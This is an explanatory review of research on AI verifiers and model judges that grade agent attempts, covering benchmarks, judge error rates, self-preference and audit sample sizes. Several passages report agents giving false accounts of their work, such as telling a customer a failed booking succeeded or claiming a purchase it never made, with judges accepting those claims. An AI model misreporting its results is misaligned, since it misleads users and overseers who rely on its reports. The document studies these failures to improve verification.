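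On 52 failed attempts from τ-bench, the new rubric reduced false passes from nine to six. That is one third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. All three newly caught attempts came from the airline tasks. In one, the booking software reported that the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

The judge would still be poor at selecting correct attempts. With either rubric, it passed only two of the ten correct attempts, so six of the eight it passed with the new rubric were wrong. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might make better use of the same rubric.

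### Instructions for finding the evidence

A rubric can describe a good result without telling the judge where to look for evidence of it. In *SkillTV-Bench*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instruct the judge to plan its inspection first by deciding what to check, where the evidence should be and how much would be enough. The judge then inspects the agent's files, logs what it finds and gives a verdict. It also sees the agent's "skills", written procedures for particular kinds of work.

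As with RubricForge, a model rewrote the instructions after studying misjudged attempts. A new version had to score better on a fixed set of 36 attempts, with extra weight on rejecting failures. Han and colleagues then tested the judges on 203 attempts at 14 other tasks. For each task, the program drew up to ten stored attempts and picked one at random from those the judge had passed. A single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time.

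| Judge | Success with ten attempts | Number of attempts with the best result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.3% | 9 |
| Majority vote of three models | 31.3% | 5 |
| Agent without the instructions | 33.9% | 5 |
| Agent with the first version | 30.4% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a rubric for each task | 38.4% | 10 |
| Agent with the refined version | 45.5% | 10 |

The first version did worse than no instructions, so the refined version's improvement did not come simply from having a written procedure. That version mostly reduced false passes, from 105 of the 156 wrong attempts to 71, which is still nearly half. It also passed fewer of the 47 correct attempts, 34 instead of 38.

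Two of the other judges did best with five attempts and worse with more. When a program picks at random among the attempts that pass, extra attempts can lower the expected success rate only on tasks where the judge does worse than chance. Some of the decline may therefore be luck, especially since there were only 14 tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by about seven percentage points. The refined judge's lead over the rubric is also about seven points.

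The test set may overlap with the set of 36 attempts, which would make the 45.5% too high. Han and colleagues state that they never used test labels to refine the instructions, but they also describe the 36 attempts as preserving "all 14 task families", and the test set also has 14 tasks.

### Pruning at every stage

Even an expert can't judge some work as simply right or wrong. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney et al., 2025) studies a system that turns a table of data into a chart with a written insight. The system summarises the data, designs charts and interprets them. With five options at each of these three stages, one run can produce up to 125 reports.

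Selective TTS, a method from Gan and colleagues, uses a separate judge at each stage to discard weak options before the next stage builds on them. This frees computing for more runs. Gan and colleagues argue that when a single judge guides repeated revisions of one report, its mistakes accumulate, whereas a stage judge's mistakes affect only one choice.

With the number of model calls held constant, discarding 60% of the options at each stage raised the average report score from 61.64 to 65.86 out of 100 and reduced the standard deviation from 13.36 to 8.16. Discarding options at random lowered the average, and discarding them only at the last stage raised it much less, so the early judges contributed to the gain. These comparisons didn't include repeated revision, so they don't test the argument about accumulated mistakes.

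Discarding 80% of the options at each stage did worse than discarding 60%. At 80%, only one option survives each stage, and a stage judge may favor different options from the final judge. If each judge has an 80% chance of keeping the most promising option, that option has a 51% chance of surviving all three stages. If keeping two options raises each judge's chance of retaining it to 95%, its chance of surviving all three rises to 86%.

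The scores come from a language model, so their meaning depends on how well it matches human taste. Gan and colleagues wrote three judge prompts of increasing strictness and compared their rankings with those of four people experienced in data analysis. The strictest prompt agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.55 on the main dataset, which means it ordered about 78% of pairs the same way as the people did. But they used GPT-4o as the judge for this comparison, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano both to prune and to score the results in the main experiment. Part of the gain may therefore reflect GPT-4.1-nano's preferences.

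The average also covers every report that survived, so discarding weak options raises it even if the best report is no better. The four annotators compared the highest-scoring reports from different levels of pruning and found them about equally good. A user who wants a single report may therefore gain little from pruning.

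## How far verifiers can be trusted where the truth is costly

To measure how often a verifier errs, researchers need attempts whose correctness they know. They usually take these from a benchmark with a check hidden from both the agent and the verifier, then use the check to count false passes and false fails. This is a fair test of whether a verifier can manage without the answers, but it covers only tasks for which someone managed to write a check, while people want verifiers for tasks that have none.

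### What may not carry over from benchmarks

Benchmark tasks tend to have clearer goals than real requests, because their designers often remove ambiguity, as Yao and colleagues did for τ-bench. A real airline's verifier also has to handle ambiguous requests.

Benchmark records can also be shorter than real ones. Han and colleagues built SkillTV-Bench from 1,274 attempts at 85 tasks. They dropped overlong records and tasks where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, which left 681 attempts at 50 tasks. Judges become less accurate as records grow, so error rates measured on shorter records probably underestimate the errors on longer ones.

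As agents improve and failures become rarer, a verifier with the same error rates will be wrong in a larger share of its rejections. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 attempts are wrong, it rejects 240 wrong attempts and 70 correct ones. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 8 wrong attempts and 99 correct ones, and a person reviewing its rejections would soon stop taking them seriously. A serious failure that happens once in several thousand conversations, such as cancelling another customer's ticket, may not occur in a benchmark.

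### Judges compared with human experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with people on 1,302 attempts by four models at five sets of web tasks. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the attempts using the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. They settled disagreements by discussion. A second person labelled one agent's WebArena attempts and agreed with the first label 89.3% of the time. About 42% of that agent's attempts succeeded, so two people labelling at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time.

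None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70%, which means at least 30% of the attempts each one accepted were wrong. The false-pass rate is instead the share of wrong attempts that a judge accepts. The published percentages imply the following rates for 934 of the attempts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The rules are the benchmarks' own automatic checks, and the experts' labels serve as ground truth.

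| Tasks | GPT-4o: correct attempts passed | GPT-4o: wrong attempts passed | Rules: correct attempts passed | Rules: wrong attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 86% | 20% | 58% | 4% |
| WebArena | 89% | 24% | 54% | 9% |
| WorkArena++ | 56% | 6% | 38% | 1% |
| All three | 81% | 15% | 52% | 4% |

The same judge with the same prompt passed four times as many wrong attempts on WebArena as on WorkArena++, a set of multi-step tasks in business software. An estimate of what best-of-N could achieve on one benchmark would be badly wrong if it relied on the judge's error rate on the other.

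Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of what it had done. In one case, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. More generally, how an attempt is presented can sway a judge regardless of what the attempt achieved.

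The experts also marked attempts in which unnecessary actions could have side effects, such as buying products nobody asked for. When GPT-4o mini flagged an attempt for such actions, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. When it worked from the final screenshot, it also missed two thirds of the attempts the experts had marked. A judge that is tolerable at recognising success may therefore be no help in detecting harm.

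### When the benchmark's check is wrong

The rules in the table rejected almost half of the correct attempts. In one WebArena task, the user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule requires the answer "Acadia National Park" and fails an agent that gives the same name in a full sentence. Such errors can also change which agent ranks higher. Under the rules, Qwen2.5-VL beat GPT-4o on WebArena, 29.5% to 25.6%, but the experts put GPT-4o ahead, 42.3% to 33.3%.

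Errors in the rules also distort measurements of verifiers. If researchers scored a perfect verifier, one that agrees with the experts on all 934 attempts, against the rules, it would seem to pass 15% of wrong attempts and reject 18% of correct ones. That apparent false-pass rate is as high as the GPT-4o judge's real one. A verifier could score better by learning to reproduce the rules' mistakes, and training it on labels from those rules would encourage this.

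The rules also accept wrong answers, such as the eigenvalue function that passed its benchmark's tests before Agent-as-a-Verifier found a matrix on which it failed. Epoch AI, a research group, reviews benchmarks for faults of this kind. In one batch of reviews, it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to grade four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

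Having people produce all the labels avoids rigid rules but takes much more work. A common compromise is to let models filter the labels and have people check a sample, as Li and colleagues did for ToolPRMBench. The sample has to be large enough to reveal the mistakes the models share.

### Newer judges on plausible failures

SkillTV-Bench tests more recent judges on finished work in fields such as finance, robotics and software engineering. Its labels come from each task's own tests, so they may have the faults just described. The published scores imply these rates for its 203 test attempts.

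| Judge | Correct attempts passed | Wrong attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 79% |
| Majority of the three | 85% | 70% |

GPT-5.2 passed wrong attempts slightly more often than correct ones, so a pass from it was no evidence of success. The other two models passed most attempts, both correct and wrong. Han and colleagues attribute the errors to failed attempts that look plausible.

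These models are newer and more capable than GPT-4o, yet their false-pass rates are several times higher than its 15% on web tasks. The rates are higher because the tasks and the kinds of failure are different, not because the judges have become worse. Selecting tasks that agents sometimes solve and sometimes fail also probably removed many obvious failures. A model judge's false-pass rate on one kind of work is therefore weak evidence about its rate on another.

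### Judging work that has no test

Some work cannot be reliably tested even after it is finished. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) examined whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Much of this research concerns risks from future systems, so nobody can yet establish which proposals are best, and the preferences of experienced researchers have to stand in for the truth.

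Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between members of different pairs, who had not discussed the proposals with each other.

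Researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher was very confident in the revised judgment, and requiring the scores to differ by at least two points added about 15 percentage points. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs that met both conditions. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels on an estimated 77% of these pairs.

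That 77% applies to the clearest cases. On an ordinary pair of proposals, one researcher's preference barely predicted another's. An analysis of the recorded discussions attributed 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future systems would behave, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

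The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, and the worst on about 41%. A model that guessed would reach 60% on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, so if 19 models guessed independently, there would be an even chance that at least one did so. Fable's result may still be real, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. The other 18 models, including the later Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored within the range expected from guessing.

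Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

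A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this for the researchers, who had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. Their labels are quick expert impressions, so a model that disagrees with one is not necessarily wrong.

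Models do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended machine learning problems with measurable scores. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The two tests covered different subjects and used different models, so the contrast isn't exact. But it suggests that when an experiment can produce a score, running it may be worth more than asking another judge to predict the result, even if the experiment is expensive.

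Ordinary office work falls between these cases, because an employer can judge it but can't reduce the judgment to a quick test. Epoch AI had models do some of its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it sets for people. The leading models averaged 65% in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard in a November round. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

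### One model as agent and judge

A judge's preference for its own model's work hardly changes the ranking when all the attempts come from that model, because each gets roughly the same advantage. The preference does harm when attempts by several models compete, or when the judge has to decide whether an attempt is good enough to submit. It would also keep a model from replacing its own draft with a better one from another model.

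More capable models may not be less prone to favoring their own outputs when they act as verifiers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and could make it worse.

Shared blind spots affect every kind of selection, including selection among one model's own attempts. Suppose the flight agent's model misreads the policy as giving every passenger a free checked bag, and this error causes 40% of the agent's wrong attempts. When the same model judges the attempts, it passes all of those. If it catches 80% of the other wrong attempts, its false-pass rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52%. A weaker model that reads the policy correctly and catches 70% of wrong attempts of every kind has a false-pass rate of 30%. If both models pass 90% of correct attempts, a pass from the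 weaker model multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by 3, while a pass from the agent's own model multiplies them by only 1.7.

### Scores that feed a memory

The damage can grow if the agent learns from its own verdicts. SelfSuite, for example, saves lessons from past tasks and records whether each one preceded a pass or a failure, as decided by judges that the agent's own model wrote.

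Suppose the flight agent charges correctly for bags in 60% of the relevant conversations. Its judge shares the misreading, so it passes every wrong charge and only half of the correct ones. The recorded success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 70%. In the agent's memory, the wrong lesson, "the first bag is free", has a recorded success rate of 100%, while the correct lesson has one of 50%. If the agent comes to follow only the lesson with the higher rate, its recorded success rate rises to 100% and its true success rate falls to zero.

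Real systems have some protection against this, because an error from the environment is evidence against a bad lesson, whatever score the judge gives. This may be why ACE's playbook of lessons helped on AppWorld, where faulty code fails visibly, but not on τ²-Bench. SelfSuite did better than the plain agent on both, so any harm from scoring its own work didn't outweigh the benefits of its retries and lessons, at least over sets of 50 tasks.

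A company could watch for the problem by periodically running the agent on a fixed set of expert-labelled tasks, without saving anything to memory. If the recorded success rate rises but the rate on the fixed set doesn't, the system is reinforcing the judge's mistakes.

### Independent judges, outside evidence and abstention

Using a different model as the judge removes misreadings specific to the agent's model but leaves those that most models share. The three judges on SkillTV-Bench came from three companies, and their majority vote still passed 70% of wrong attempts. A company should therefore measure whether a second model makes different mistakes before relying on it as an independent check.

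Judges are less likely to share a mistake when they use evidence from the environment, since a database query returns the same date to all of them. VAGEN and VeriCUA both cut false passes by about half by inspecting the machine. But a judge also has to know what to look for. On SkillTV-Bench, an agent that could open the files but had no special instructions passed two thirds of wrong attempts, about the same as Gemini did with only a prompt. Outside evidence also doesn't help judge a research proposal, because the relevant facts don't exist yet.

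A verifier can abstain when it has too little evidence and leave the case to a person. This works if the verifier can tell which of its judgments are reliable. The researchers in TASTE could do so to some extent, but they were strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. A verifier with the same standard would leave most cases to a person. Models may be worse at recognizing which of their judgments are reliable, since the confidence agents stated in Mehta's tests was close to useless.

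### What 50 expert checks can establish

Expert labels on the company's own tasks avoid most of the problems with benchmarks, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an agent solves 30% of its tasks, and experts check 50 random attempts. They find 35 wrong, 7 of which the verifier had passed. The estimated false-pass rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 37%. If the verifier passes 90% of correct attempts, the formula for unlimited attempts gives a delivered success rate between 51% and 82%.

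The same audit gives an even less precise estimate for a better agent. If the agent solves 80% of its tasks, about 10 of the 50 attempts will be wrong. Two false passes among those ten again give an estimated false-pass rate of 20%, but the interval now runs from 3% to 56%. To narrow it to about five points either way, the experts would need roughly 250 wrong attempts, so they would have to check more than 1,200 attempts in all.

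Experts' mistakes also matter more when the agent is good. Suppose they mislabel one attempt in 20, independently of the verifier's errors. If the agent solves 80% of its tasks, a verifier that actually passes 20% of wrong attempts would appear to pass 32% of them, because about one in six of the attempts labelled wrong is in fact correct.

If the company wants to know how often customers get a wrong result, experts should use its 50 checks on attempts that the selector actually submitted. If 33 of the 50 are correct, the estimated share of correct submissions is 66%, with an interval from about 51% to 79%. A random sample of passing attempts could give too high a figure, because a selector that picks the highest score tends to pick attempts that were scored too high. Checking only submissions would miss the good attempts that the verifier rejected.

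Choosing between two verifiers takes fewer labels than measuring either one precisely, because only the attempts on which they disagree can show which is more accurate. If they give different verdicts on 50 of 400 attempts, experts need to check only those 50. Suppose one verifier is right on 35 of them and the other on 15. Two equally accurate verifiers would split at least that unevenly less than 1% of the time.
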